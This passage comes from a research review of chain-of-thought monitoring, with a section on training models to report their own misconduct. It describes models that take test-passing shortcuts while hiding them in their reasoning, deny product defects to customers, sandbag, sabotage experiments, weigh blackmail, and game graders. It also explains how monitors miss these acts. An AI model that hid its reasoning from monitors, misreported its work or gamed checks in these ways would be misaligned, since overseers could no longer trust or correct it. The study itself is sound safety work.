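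Google reported a similar case in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, the company accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone tracking only the openly discussed shortcuts could have concluded that the training was going well.

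Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic has also disclosed that it accidentally trained on the reasoning of some models.

Keeping graders away from the reasoning does not remove all the pressure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes several indirect routes:

- The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to look good may make the reasoning look good too.
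- People who rate answers may also see the reasoning, and their preferences can then find their way into the reward.
- Developers may use a monitor to find flaws in their training tasks and fix them. Over many training runs, the flaws that survive are the ones that models exploited without writing about it.
- If a company shows the reasoning to its users, it has a commercial motive to make it inoffensive.

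The third route is hard to avoid, because finding such flaws is one of the most useful things a monitor does. A developer can limit the damage by also looking for flaws without reading the reasoning, such as by inspecting the programs that pass a test.

### When can a developer safely train the reasoning?

Ruling out all training that affects the reasoning would be too strict. In the example above, the harm came from a conflict between the tests, which rewarded shortcuts, and the penalty for mentioning them. The model could do well on both only by taking shortcuts without mentioning them. If the tests had been impossible to cheat, a penalty for planning to cheat would have conflicted little with the reward for passing them.

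The same argument suggests checking whether a reward for the reasoning would conflict with the reward for the task before adding it. A reward for writing in English probably does little harm, because a model rarely needs another language to solve its task. A penalty on mentions of cheating is dangerous whenever cheating earns reward. The risk from a length penalty lies in between. It doesn't single out incriminating sentences, but it encourages the model to drop any sentence it doesn't need, which often includes statements of its intentions.

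The effect of a penalty also depends on the evidence used to apply it. In the coding example, suppose the developer detects 90% of shortcuts by examining the finished program, whether or not the model mentions them in its reasoning. Mentioned and unmentioned shortcuts then both earn 0.28, less than the 0.40 for honest work, so the model gains nothing by hiding a shortcut. This works only to the extent that the developer can detect shortcuts without the reasoning, and a monitor is most needed where that is difficult.

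*Chain of Thought Monitorability* suggests that a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if grading the steps of a model's reasoning made the model much better behaved. It would be hard to confirm the improvement, though, because the usual evidence comes from the reasoning, which this training makes a less reliable signal. The developer would need separate evidence, such as tests in which the model's actions alone reveal misconduct.

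Evaluations can catch at least the cruder losses of monitorability. Guan and colleagues deliberately trained models under direct pressure on their reasoning, and their tests detected the resulting loss. Running such tests at intervals during training would show a developer roughly when monitorability began to decline. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* suggests that the developer could then return to an earlier version of the model, which would mean losing whatever the model had learned since.

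## Can a language model be trained to reason in a way a monitor can use?

If training has made a model's reasoning less informative, the developer might be able to repair it with further training instead of returning to an earlier version. The developer could reward reasoning that leads a monitor to the right verdict, but would then have to know in advance what the monitor will look for. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar instead reward reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict. Their training uses no monitor, so the model gets no feedback on how to evade one.

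Bakker and Anwar compare written reasoning to the features inside a classifier, which may lose distinctions that the classifier's task doesn't require. Similarly, ordinary training shapes a model's reasoning only to produce good answers, so the reasoning may omit details that matter only to a monitor. Since nobody can list every kind of misconduct beforehand, they try to make the reasoning keep as much information about the output as possible.

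### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output. The goal of the training is to increase the mutual information I(O; Z | X), which is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already has the prompt.

To estimate it, the model responds to the same prompt n times, which gives n pairs of reasoning z_i and output o_i. The team then computes how likely the model is to write each output after each of the n pieces of reasoning. With π for these probabilities and |o_i| for the output's length in tokens, the reward for pair i is:

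r_i = (1/|o_i|) · [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log (the average over k of π(o_i | x, z_k))]

Suppose the output is a single token and there are two pieces of reasoning. The output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after both, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would not help predict the output.

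A model could raise its average reward by improving reasoning that is already informative. To prevent this, the team caps rewards for each prompt at the 75th percentile. The most informative quarter of responses then get the same reward, so training concentrates on the rest.

### Keeping the meaning of the reasoning fixed

The reward alone would allow a model to reason in a private code. For example, the model could write "I'll solve the general problem" before every program that cheats and "I'll cheat" before every honest one. Its reasoning would then predict its output perfectly but mislead every reader. The autoencoder in Denamganaï's example, which swaps "trademark" and "copyright", has the same flaw.

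Bakker and Anwar therefore limit how much the output that follows a given piece of reasoning can change. They measure the change with the χ² divergence between the new model and the original:

χ² = the sum over outputs o of [π_new(o | x, z) − π_old(o | x, z)]² / π_old(o | x, z)

Suppose that after some reasoning the original model writes an honest program 90% of the time and a cheating one 10% of the time. The divergence is 0.11 if the new model's rates are 80% and 20%, and 1.78 if both are 50%. The coding experiment described below had a budget of 0.4, which would allow the smaller shift but not the larger one. During training, a controller raises the weight of the penalty whenever the divergence exceeds the budget.

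The limit applies to each piece of reasoning separately, so the model can still change its overall behavior by reasoning differently. For example, if it used to plan to cheat in most cases and now plans an honest solution, its programs will change even though each plan still leads to the same kind of program. The training applies the mutual-information reward only to the reasoning tokens and the divergence penalty only to the output tokens.

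### Information about the output can leave out the misconduct

The reward comes from an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, in which Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) also worked out what it can't guarantee. Let Y be the property that a monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats, and suppose that Y depends only on the prompt and the output. Then:

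I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

Only the first term on the right helps the monitor, but the reward increases the sum of both terms. Suppose a program either cheats or doesn't, and its main variable is named either "n" or "x", with all four combinations equally likely. Reasoning that gives only the variable's name carries ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of information about the output, but none about whether the program cheats.

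Anwar and colleagues also show that reading the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2·I(Y; Z | X)), compared with reading only the prompt. If I(Y; Z | X), the information about cheating, is 0.02, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. The reasoning must therefore contain some information about the output to help the monitor, but this alone is not enough.

A real monitor can fall short of the ideal in two ways. It may misread the reasoning and so fail to predict the program the model will write, or it may predict the program correctly but not recognize that it cheats. The mutual-information reward addresses neither problem. A monitor built from the same model would interpret the reasoning exactly as the monitored model does, so it would avoid the first problem, but it could still fail to recognize cheating.

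The assumption that Y depends only on the prompt and the output also implies that an ideal monitor with access to the finished program would learn nothing more about cheating from the reasoning. In practice, the reasoning is useful because it comes before the action, when a system can still stop the model, and because a stated plan may be easier to understand than a long program. The analysis may not apply to properties of the model itself, such as whether it knows it is being tested.

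### Repairing reasoning that training had damaged

Bakker and Anwar tested their method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons. They used no task reward, misconduct labels or feedback from a monitor.

In the compression experiment, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was trained to answer science questions with less text. Another language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how complete it was and how easily a person could follow it. The combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The repair recovered 56.3% of this loss and kept 80.2% of the savings in tokens. It also recovered 42% of the loss on a broad knowledge test and 24% on competition mathematics, neither of which was used in the training. Two judge models from other companies measured almost the same improvement on the science questions.

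This repair is the least convincing of the three. The original loss was only 0.31 points, and the repair recovered about 0.18 points. Bakker and Anwar also trained a control model that was rewarded for every token of reasoning, and it was competitive here, so much of the benefit may come just from letting the model write more. The repair also did not reverse one side effect of compression. After an adjustment for length, the share of reasoning that followed instructions about its form rose from 3.2% to 6.1% during compression and was 6.0% or 7.0% after the repair, depending on the divergence budget.

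The coding experiment started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. Its training had rewarded it for passing two visible tests per task and for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning. It often wrote programs that returned the right answers only for the visible tests. When asked for a function that converts degrees to radians, it explained the correct formula in its reasoning but wrote a program that handled only 90 and 60 degrees. These programs failed a third, hidden test.

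After the repair, one version of the model still wrote this program, but now wrote in its reasoning that it was "only handling these specific cases". Another version wrote a correct program. The table gives results on 192 new tasks. The monitor sees only the reasoning, and its recall is the share of cheating programs it flags.

| Training after the damage | Programs that cheat | Fully correct programs | Recall | False-positive rate |
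|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Full method without the cap on rewards | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| Full method without the divergence limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

The control with longer reasoning matched the full method's average length, so length explains little of the gain. The last two rows have higher recall, but a much larger share of their alarms were false. Pooled over all runs, 77% of alarms were real with the full method, 55% without the cap and 23% without the divergence limit. Some of the alarms counted as false were arguably justified. In at least one run without the cap, the model often said it planned to cheat but then failed even the visible tests, and the scoring did not count that as cheating.

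After the repair, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating programs. On a task to find the smallest number in a list, the repaired models cheated in 6 of 20 attempts, and the monitor missed all six. In one of those attempts, the reasoning described a general solution while the program recognized the two test lists.

The customer-support experiment was based on a finding by Haskins and colleagues. They had trained a model on invented documents that first taught it to hide product defects from customers and then described a monitor that reads its reasoning. The model began to disguise its reasoning, even though the documents contained no examples of this. Bakker and Anwar reproduced the result with GPT-OSS-120B. When a customer asked about a defect listed in the company's internal records, the model denied it 55.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. The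 model's reasoning was typically that no public advisory existed, so the answer should be no.

After the repair, the model denied the defect 24.5% of the time and disclosed it 74.6% of the time. The monitor's recall on the remaining denials rose to 93.1%, and its false-positive rate fell from 9.4% to 0.8%. Rewarding longer reasoning left recall at 38.8% and made the model avoid answering two thirds of these questions. Without the cap on rewards, recall reached only 67.7%, so the cap helped much more here than in the coding experiment.

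The full results average only two training runs, which differed a lot in how often the model still lied. The team also failed to reproduce the damage in two other models, so the evidence for this repair comes from only one model.

### Does the model reveal misconduct or stop it?

Repair can reduce the number of undetected offenses in two ways. The model can keep misbehaving but say so in its reasoning, which Bakker and Anwar call revelation, or it can change both its reasoning and its behavior, which they call replacement. Both help the user, but only revelation makes the monitor better at catching the offenses that remain.

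Multiplying the reported rates roughly shows how much each contributed. The table shows undetected offenses per 100 programs in the coding experiment and per 100 questions about a real defect in the customer-support experiment.

| | Coding | Customer support |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 85 | 34 |
| If only the rate of misconduct had changed | 26 | 15 |
| If only recall had changed | 54 | 4 |
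| After the repair | 17 | 2 |

Most of the improvement in coding came from the model cheating less, while in customer support the better recall mattered more.

In a further test, the team gave the repaired coding model's reasoning to the damaged model and let it write the program. The damaged model wrote a correct program for 47.6% of tasks, compared with 12.0% when it followed its own reasoning. The repaired model wrote a correct program for 48.2%. The damaged model could already turn an honest plan into an honest program, and the repair mainly taught it to write honest plans.

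After the repair, the model's remaining misconduct was easier to detect, at least for this monitor. To check whether recall had risen only because the repaired model stopped committing the offenses that were hardest to detect, Bakker and Anwar compared only tasks on which both models cheated. On those tasks, recall was under 2% before the repair and 37.8% after it. Among programs that used the damaged model's usual trick of checking for a test input, recall was 42.4% after the repair.

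The reward favors any reasoning that matches the behavior that follows, including an open plan to cheat followed by cheating, so it does not favor honest behavior. Bakker and Anwar suggest that the coding model moved toward honest programs because it already knew how to carry out an honest plan and was less used to carrying out an open plan to cheat. A model with different habits might learn to cheat openly instead. In customer support, the average rate of denial fell to 14% after 500 training steps and then rose to 24.5% by step 700, while recall kept rising. The two runs differ enough that this reversal may be chance, but the reward permits such a result.

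### Tests on models that nobody had damaged

Bakker and Anwar tested whether the method helps an ordinary model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They trained a separate copy for each of three collections of harmful requests. A monitor read the beginning of the model's reasoning and predicted whether the reply would be safe. A linear probe made the same prediction from the model's activations at that point. The table gives the balanced accuracy of each, which is the average of its accuracy on safe replies and its accuracy on unsafe replies.

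| Requests | Unsafe replies | Monitor of the text | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7% → 19.0% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1% → 22.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 21.9% → 22.8% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

These gains came with slightly shorter reasoning, and rewarding longer reasoning mostly made prediction worse. The probe's improvement shows that training aimed at the text also made the activations more informative, which is useful for a system that relies on them.

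Not every measure improved. On StrongREJECT, the F1 score for unsafe replies fell from 57.7% to 53.9% for the text monitor and from 64.0% to 59.0% for the probe. The drop may partly reflect safer behavior, since unsafe replies had become rarer, which tends to lower F1. An operator who mainly cares about catching unsafe replies would still need to check the drop.

The team also tested whether the reasoning affected the answer. They stopped the model at successive points in its reasoning, let it finish many times from each, and looked for passages that changed the probability of its original answer by at least ten percentage points. On ethical questions, the share of GPT-OSS-20B's responses with at least one such passage in their reasoning rose from 15% to 18%, or from 24% to 32% when the prompt nudged the model toward one answer. With only 100 questions, the first increase could easily be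 chance, and the second is borderline. The reasoning also became about twice as long, and the share of passages that mattered fell from 7.3% to 4.3% without the nudge and from 8.6% to 5.9% with it, so a monitor would have to read more to find each one.

On the harmful requests, cutting the reasoning short affected the outcome no more after training than before. The trained model was less likely to plan to comply with a harmful request and then give a safe answer, which seems to explain the improvement there. Fewer such mismatches make the monitor more accurate, but they are weaker evidence that the reasoning drives the model's behavior.

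### Rewarding the monitor's accuracy

*Reasoning under pressure* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested the more obvious method of rewarding the model when a monitor judges it correctly. This differs from rewarding a clean report, because a model that cheats earns the reward only if the monitor flags it. According to Bakker and Anwar, the gains were limited and inconsistent, possibly because a right-or-wrong verdict gives little information about how the reasoning should change.

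Anwar and colleagues got better results from a reward of this kind. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three tasks with loopholes: programming with visible tests, mathematics in which any negative number counted as correct, and translating theorems into the proof language Lean, where a meaningless statement could pass the check. Training on all three tasks also rewarded the model for appearing honest to a monitor. The direct method added 1 to the reward if the monitor's verdict was correct and subtracted 1 if it was wrong. On programming and mathematics, the mutual-information reward led to about the same final monitor accuracy as the direct method, but did not require knowing whether the model had cheated on each output.

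The experiments also showed that reasoning can become misleading even without a reward for appearing honest. When the models were rewarded only for the task, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply on mathematics and Lean. The models wrote plausible mathematical reasoning but still used the loophole. Adding the reward for appearing honest made this worse on all three tasks. When the mutual-information reward was added too, the programming model stopped cheating, the mathematics model never learned to cheat, and the Lean model still cheated, but less often.

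The evidence on rewarding a monitor's accuracy is therefore mixed. This reward can work when the developer has reliable labels for misconduct, but the developer could then also penalize the misconduct directly. The stronger argument for the mutual-information reward is that it needs no labels, so it might also help with misconduct that nobody anticipated.

### Teaching a model to name what influenced it

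Fu, Li and colleagues at Yale (2026) take a more targeted approach in *Learning to Be Monitored*. They built pairs of prompts that differ by one addition, such as a medical finding, a suggested answer, pressure to do badly on a test or an incentive to deceive. They then used three methods to train models to explain in their reasoning how the addition affected their decision.

In supervised fine-tuning, a copy of the model receives extra instructions to describe the role of the added information. Another language model screens the copy's responses, and the original model learns to produce the good ones without the extra instructions.

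In reinforcement learning, one call to a judge model checks whether the answer meets a target, such as the deceptive answer that the incentive encourages. A separate call checks whether the reasoning commits to that target and gives the added information as the reason. The rewards are:

| | Reasoning credits the addition | Reasoning doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Answer meets the target | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't meet the target | −2 | 0 |

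In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes its own reasoning, and a frozen copy of the original model computes each token's probability with and without the extra instructions. The student learns to match a mixture of the two sets of probabilities. With an even mixture, a token that has a probability of 0.1 without the instructions and 0.5 with them gets a target of 0.3. Only the reasoning tokens count toward the loss.

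Worryingly, when a prompt encourages deception, the reinforcement-learning scheme gives a model a reward of 4 for deceiving openly and nothing for staying honest. This may be acceptable for a research model meant to be easy to monitor, but a developer who trained a product this way would need a separate reward for honesty. The monitorability scores would not reveal the problem, because they measure whether a monitor detects the influence of the added information, not how often the model is influenced.

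In one of the paper's examples of successful training, the prompt asks how to market a privacy app that secretly collects data, and warns that downloads may suffer if the advertising doesn't mention privacy. The original model reasoned that it must refuse to deceive people, then promoted the app's privacy anyway. After training with any of the three methods, the model gave the same dishonest answer, but its reasoning connected the answer to the pressure for downloads. Three monitors judged each piece of reasoning four times. They detected the influence of that pressure in one of 12 judgments before training and in all 12 after each method.

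### The usual score can overstate detection

To measure their results, Fu and colleagues had to correct the score that Guan and colleagues use for hints. In the earlier example, a hint accounts for at least 71% of a model's D answers, and a monitor that attributes half of the D answers to the hint gets a recall of 0.71.

That calculation assumes the monitor flagged the right half. Suppose that out of 100 D answers, the hint caused 71, and the model would have given the other 29 anyway. The monitor flags 50. At best, all 50 are among the 71, which gives a recall of 71%. At worst, the monitor flags all 29 of the others and only 21 of the 71, a recall of about 29%. With T for the share of target answers flagged and R for the minimum share caused by the hint, the true recall lies between these limits:

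max(0, (T + R − 1)/R) ≤ true recall ≤ min(1, T/R)

The usual score is the upper limit. Running the model separately with and without the hint can't narrow the range further, however many samples the researcher collects, because nobody observes what the model would have answered in the same run without the hint. The upper and lower limits are equal if the model never gives the target answer without the hint, or if the monitor flags all or none of the target answers. A group at OpenAI that included Guan published equivalent limits in the same month.

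The table gives Fu and colleagues' results with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor. Each score, on a scale of 0 to 100, is recall multiplied by the share of other answers that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. The first number uses the upper limit for recall and the second uses the lower limit.

| Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
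| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.9 / 69.4 | 83.0 / 78.2 | 83.8 / 83.1 | 82.5 / 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.5 / 68.3 | 75.5 / 72.3 | 74.3 / 68.4 | 74.5 / 70.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 45.8 / 36.6 | 65.3 / 50.6 | 76.3 / 61.6 | 57.2 / 45.8 |

Across three models, three methods and three monitors, the upper score rose in all 27 combinations and the lower score in 26. None of the monitors was the model used as the judge in training, so the reinforcement-learning gains don't depend on that particular judge. The largest gains were for Mistral, which started out hardest to monitor, but some for Qwen3.5-9B were close to zero.

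The choice of score can reverse the conclusion about a single task. After Qwen3.5-4B trained by self-distillation, its upper score rose by 12 points and its lower score fell by 6 on logic problems where the prompt suggested an answer. Even when both scores rise, the true recall could have decreased while staying within its range, so the results are evidence of better monitorability but don't prove it.

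The table also doesn't show which training method is best, because supervised fine-tuning had four passes through its data and more careful tuning, while the others had one pass. All the tests involved information added to a prompt, so they don't show whether the training would expose misconduct that a model starts on its own.

### Will the gains last?

Nobody has yet shown that a repaired model stays repaired after further training. Bakker and Anwar measured their models at the end of the repair, but developers often train a model again to add skills or fix faults, and a new reward for the task could undo the repair. As a precaution, developers could make the repair the last stage of training and repeat it after each update. They could also keep the mutual-information reward throughout training, as Anwar and colleagues did for 1,000 to 2,000 steps while the model was also under pressure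 to fool a monitor.

Anwar and colleagues looked for attempts to game the reward when they trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions and told it about the grading. When they told it that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, the share of reasoning that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%, and the estimated mutual information (MI) rose from 0.051 to 0.064. A judge found explicit attempts at gaming in only about 1% of cases, including one in which the model wrote that a direct match "yields high MI". Repeating the answer does not by itself make the reasoning useless. In Bakker and Anwar's experiments, deleting such copies hardly changed the monitoring results. But a more capable model with a strong reason to hide something might find a better strategy. Neither Bakker and Anwar nor Fu and colleagues tested their trained models against determined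 attempts to evade a monitor.

Long agent tasks are even harder. Computing the reward requires the probability of every output after every sampled piece of reasoning, so 16 responses to one prompt require 256 calculations. An agent may reason and act hundreds of times in one task, and each action changes what it encounters next, so sampling and scoring alternatives at every step would take far more computation. Bakker and Anwar leave this to future work, and all their tests use a single piece of reasoning followed by a single output.

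The largest model in any of these experiments has about 120 billion parameters and is well behind the best models of late 2026. Greater capability may also weaken the reward. If a model can work out its answer without writing anything, the answer will be about equally likely whatever reasoning it writes, so the reward will be close to zero. The method would then provide little training signal on tasks where the answer no longer depends on the written reasoning.

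## Can a model be trained to report its own errors and misconduct?

A model writes its reasoning to reach an answer, and a monitor has to search that reasoning for evidence of misconduct. A developer can instead ask the model for a report written for the monitor. During or after a task, the model reports whether it broke an instruction, cheated or is unsure. The report doesn't have to help with the task, so the developer can reward it for honesty alone.

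### Asking without training

A model given a place to list problems may still leave them out. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave 100 logs of an agent's work to GPT-5.6 Sol. In each log, the results of one query never came back, and the user then asked a question that only those results could answer. The model had to answer and add a structured record with a section for anything unresolved. In 71 of the 100 records, it wrote that nothing was unresolved.

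When Rocchia asked the model directly whether any data was missing, it answered yes for all 110 logs in a preliminary check, so it could recognize the problem. In a second run, 30 records mentioned the missing results, but so did the accompanying answers. No record mentioned the problem when the answer omitted it, so a monitor would have gained nothing by reading the records.

Direct questions can reveal more. In an Anthropic case study, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment and disclosed it only when asked directly. But general questions about conduct work badly. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models were asked how they would behave in described situations, and their answers had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what they did.

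### A report rewarded only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report on its own answers. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions and goals that its answer should have met, including unstated ones, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgment calls.

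A separate reward model grades the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this grade never affects the reward for the answer. If admitting to cheating lowered the answer's reward, the model would get more reward by denying it, just as a penalty for planning to cheat can teach a model to leave the plan out of its reasoning. With separate rewards, the model keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets a further reward for admitting it.

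In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the true counts were different. In its confession, the model then reported that it had not met the instruction.

The grader doesn't know whether the model cheated, so a false confession could fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty should usually pay anyway. Let v be the chance that the grader accepts an honest admission, and q the chance that it accepts a false denial. A model that has cheated earns more on average by admitting it whenever:

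v > q

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating has a higher expected reward on the task. Explaining the cheat afterwards is easy, and a grader can check a specific admission more easily than it can search a whole program for faults. If v is 0.9 and q is 0.5, the model does best by cheating and then confessing.

OpenAI tested this on word-count tasks, using the same weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. During training, the model learned to fool the grader about its answers, but it also came to confess nearly 100% of its failures. This supports keeping the rewards for answers and confessions separate, but only for a cheat that is easy to describe and check.

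### How often the model confessed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to make it cheat, scheme, break instructions or make up facts. On average across the tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

That figure is a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unreported depends on how often the model misbehaved. The model would have left one violation in ten unreported if it had misbehaved in 44% of its answers, and four in ten if it had misbehaved in 11%. OpenAI attributes almost all the unreported violations to ambiguous instructions or to mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

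Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later, somewhat improved training run. When the model had behaved well, it seldom confessed to misconduct even before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report the misconduct as a failure to meet a goal, and less likely to say it was unsure whether the misconduct had occurred.

Training may have improved the thoroughness of the model's confessions more than their honesty. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answers, but not necessarily to lie about it afterwards. A stronger test would start with a model that lies in its confessions and measure whether training stops the lying.

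Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model had read that a high score would prevent its deployment. In most of the missed cases, the trained model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to keep its score down, so a monitor wouldn't learn that the errors were deliberate.

Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to monitors in the tests that Guan and colleagues had built for written reasoning. In many cases, monitors did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, although confessions helped in some cases. In many of these tests, the monitor has to judge whether a hint influenced an answer, which a confession would not list as wrongdoing. But confessions still work when the model writes no reasoning.

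The training needs no labels for misconduct, so a developer could include it in every reinforcement-learning task. Barak and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that they hoped to test this at a larger scale.

### Admitting a hidden goal

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested models instructed to lie. They first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half, the model gives a wrong answer and then admits it when asked whether the answer was true. In the other half, it answers correctly and confirms it.

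The model then carried out four long tasks. For each, its system prompt contained a goal and instructions to keep it secret. In one task, the model had to arrange travel for visitors and book only American Airlines flights, despite much higher fares. In another, it acted as a tutor and tried to get the user's email address. Afterwards, the researchers questioned it.

Ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal, which gives an F1 score of 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had no secret goal. Further questions drew out 28% to 100% of the goal's details from the fine-tuned model, depending on the task, and none from the ordinary model. On three of the four tasks, giving the model a harmless cover story didn't reduce what it revealed. Outside monitors detected almost nothing, but the researchers had deliberately chosen tasks on which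 those monitors might fail.

The fine-tuned model reported what its prompt had told it to do, whether or not it had succeeded. Confessing also meant disobeying the system prompt, and the training had made the model less obedient in general. It followed system instructions over conflicting user instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this drop in obedience contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

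The method also makes models less accurate. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested models on factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. A model trained with the original method got 43% of them wrong, compared with at most 9% for the untrained model. Training on GPT-4.1's own mistakes, instead of wrong answers supplied by the researchers, reduced this to 11% but made the model's honesty much less robust. When a prompt told the model to defend its answer and conceal any mistake, it admitted to a mistake only 5 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on supplied wrong answers, the gap was 48 points.

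A developer can keep this damage out of the working model by training a separate copy to answer the questions. Li and colleagues had such a copy answer for unmodified GPT-4.1. Detection fell only slightly, but the copy failed to resist cover stories on some tasks where the original method had succeeded. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporting in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the system switches off while the model works, so training the adapter can't change the model's ordinary behavior.

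Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, use an adapter to make models report habits they learned in training. They tested it on 56 models with hidden behaviors. Most of these models had also learned not to confess. An AI investigator identified the hidden behavior in 59% of attempts with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. But models with no hidden behavior often reported invented ones when the adapter was applied. This makes it better suited to an audit, where someone can investigate each report, than to an automatic alarm.

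### Raising a flag during the task

Questioning an agent after a task may come too late to prevent harm. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a tool named "report_scheming" while they are misbehaving. The researchers recorded agents pursuing hidden side tasks in 45 simulated environments, then inserted a call to the tool beside each action that served the side task. They fine-tuned each model on about 400 pairs of these records. The training is meant to make agents habitually call the tool when they act covertly, not to change their goals.

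They tested three models in 15 new environments that involved writing code, administering computers and doing office work. Their main measure was:

undetected attacks = P(attack succeeds) × P(no detection, given success)

The last column of the table shows the share of successful attacks that the flag must have caught if attacks succeeded as often after training as before.

| Model | Undetected attacks before | After | Implied share caught |
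|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% | 78% |

False flags on harmless runs were close to zero. An outside monitor based on GPT-4.1, with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, let more attacks through, missing 38% to 46% of those the flag caught. The flag was better when each step looked normal, as when an agent hid a backdoor in a program or chose overpriced flights. The monitor did as well or better when a single action was suspicious, such as downloading malware. Prompts written to defeat either defense could weaken it, and using both gave the most protection.

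Training an agent to ignore malicious instructions also reduced attacks, but it cut GPT-4.1's compliance with harmless system instructions from 97% to 4%. The flag avoided this drop because it left the agent's other behavior largely unchanged.

Lee and colleagues also tested agents that had no instructions to misbehave. In these tests, an agent managing a company's email discovers that an executive wants to replace it, and it could blackmail him or leak secrets. Flag training still reduced undetected misconduct, and more training examples reduced it further.

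### Mistakes the model doesn't recognize

A model can't report an action as misconduct if it doesn't classify the action as wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026) examined 681 runs in which agents had exploited shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. The agents identified the shortcut or questioned the method in 59% of these runs. In 43% of the 681 runs, they identified the shortcut but presented it as a success. An agent that treats a shortcut as good work may describe it accurately without marking it as a violation.

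OpenAI's format may help, because the model has to compare its answer with each instruction. A confident factual mistake would still pass that check. Li and colleagues found that honesty training works mainly when the admissions match what the model believes. When they trained GPT-4.1 to give the true verdict on answers it consistently and falsely believed, most of the improvement in its honesty elsewhere disappeared.

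Uncertainty is easier for a model to report, although the wording of the question affects the result. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models for their confidence in answers to 100 trivia questions. The stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.94 for one model and 0.96 for the other. But rewording the confidence question without changing its meaning moved 4% to 9% of answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8, so an operator should set the threshold using the exact wording that the system will use.

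### Will honesty carry over to serious cases?

Barak and colleagues' argument for honesty is weakest when misconduct is hard to detect. Suppose a model has tampered with an experiment so subtly that the grader accepts a false denial 98% of the time. If the tampering is hard to explain, the grader might accept an honest admission only 90% of the time, and the model would get more reward by lying. A stronger grader or a heavy penalty for omissions would increase the incentive to be honest, but only if the grader sometimes discovers the tampering.

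During training, developers could also plant opportunities to cheat and reward the model for reporting them accurately. The model might then learn to report subtle cheating even where nobody planted an opportunity, or it might learn to recognize the planted cases and report honestly only in those.

Lee and colleagues give a different reply, which is that a model might find it hard to suppress a trained flag because developers find it hard to stop a model from continuing a familiar pattern, one reason jailbreaks work. Their results on misconduct without instructions support this, but the models they tested were far less capable than those of late 2026.

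Honesty training carries over to some very different situations, such as from school facts to secret goals. In those tests, though, the goal was written in the prompt, and a model may be unable to state a goal that it acquired in training. Shenoy and colleagues tested a model that had learned 52 behaviors, all serving a hidden aim of scoring well with a reward model. With the adapter, it reported 16 of the behaviors but never the aim. Anthropic also found that models fine-tuned to detect lies sometimes barely outperformed models that were only prompted.

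### Checking a report when nobody knows the truth

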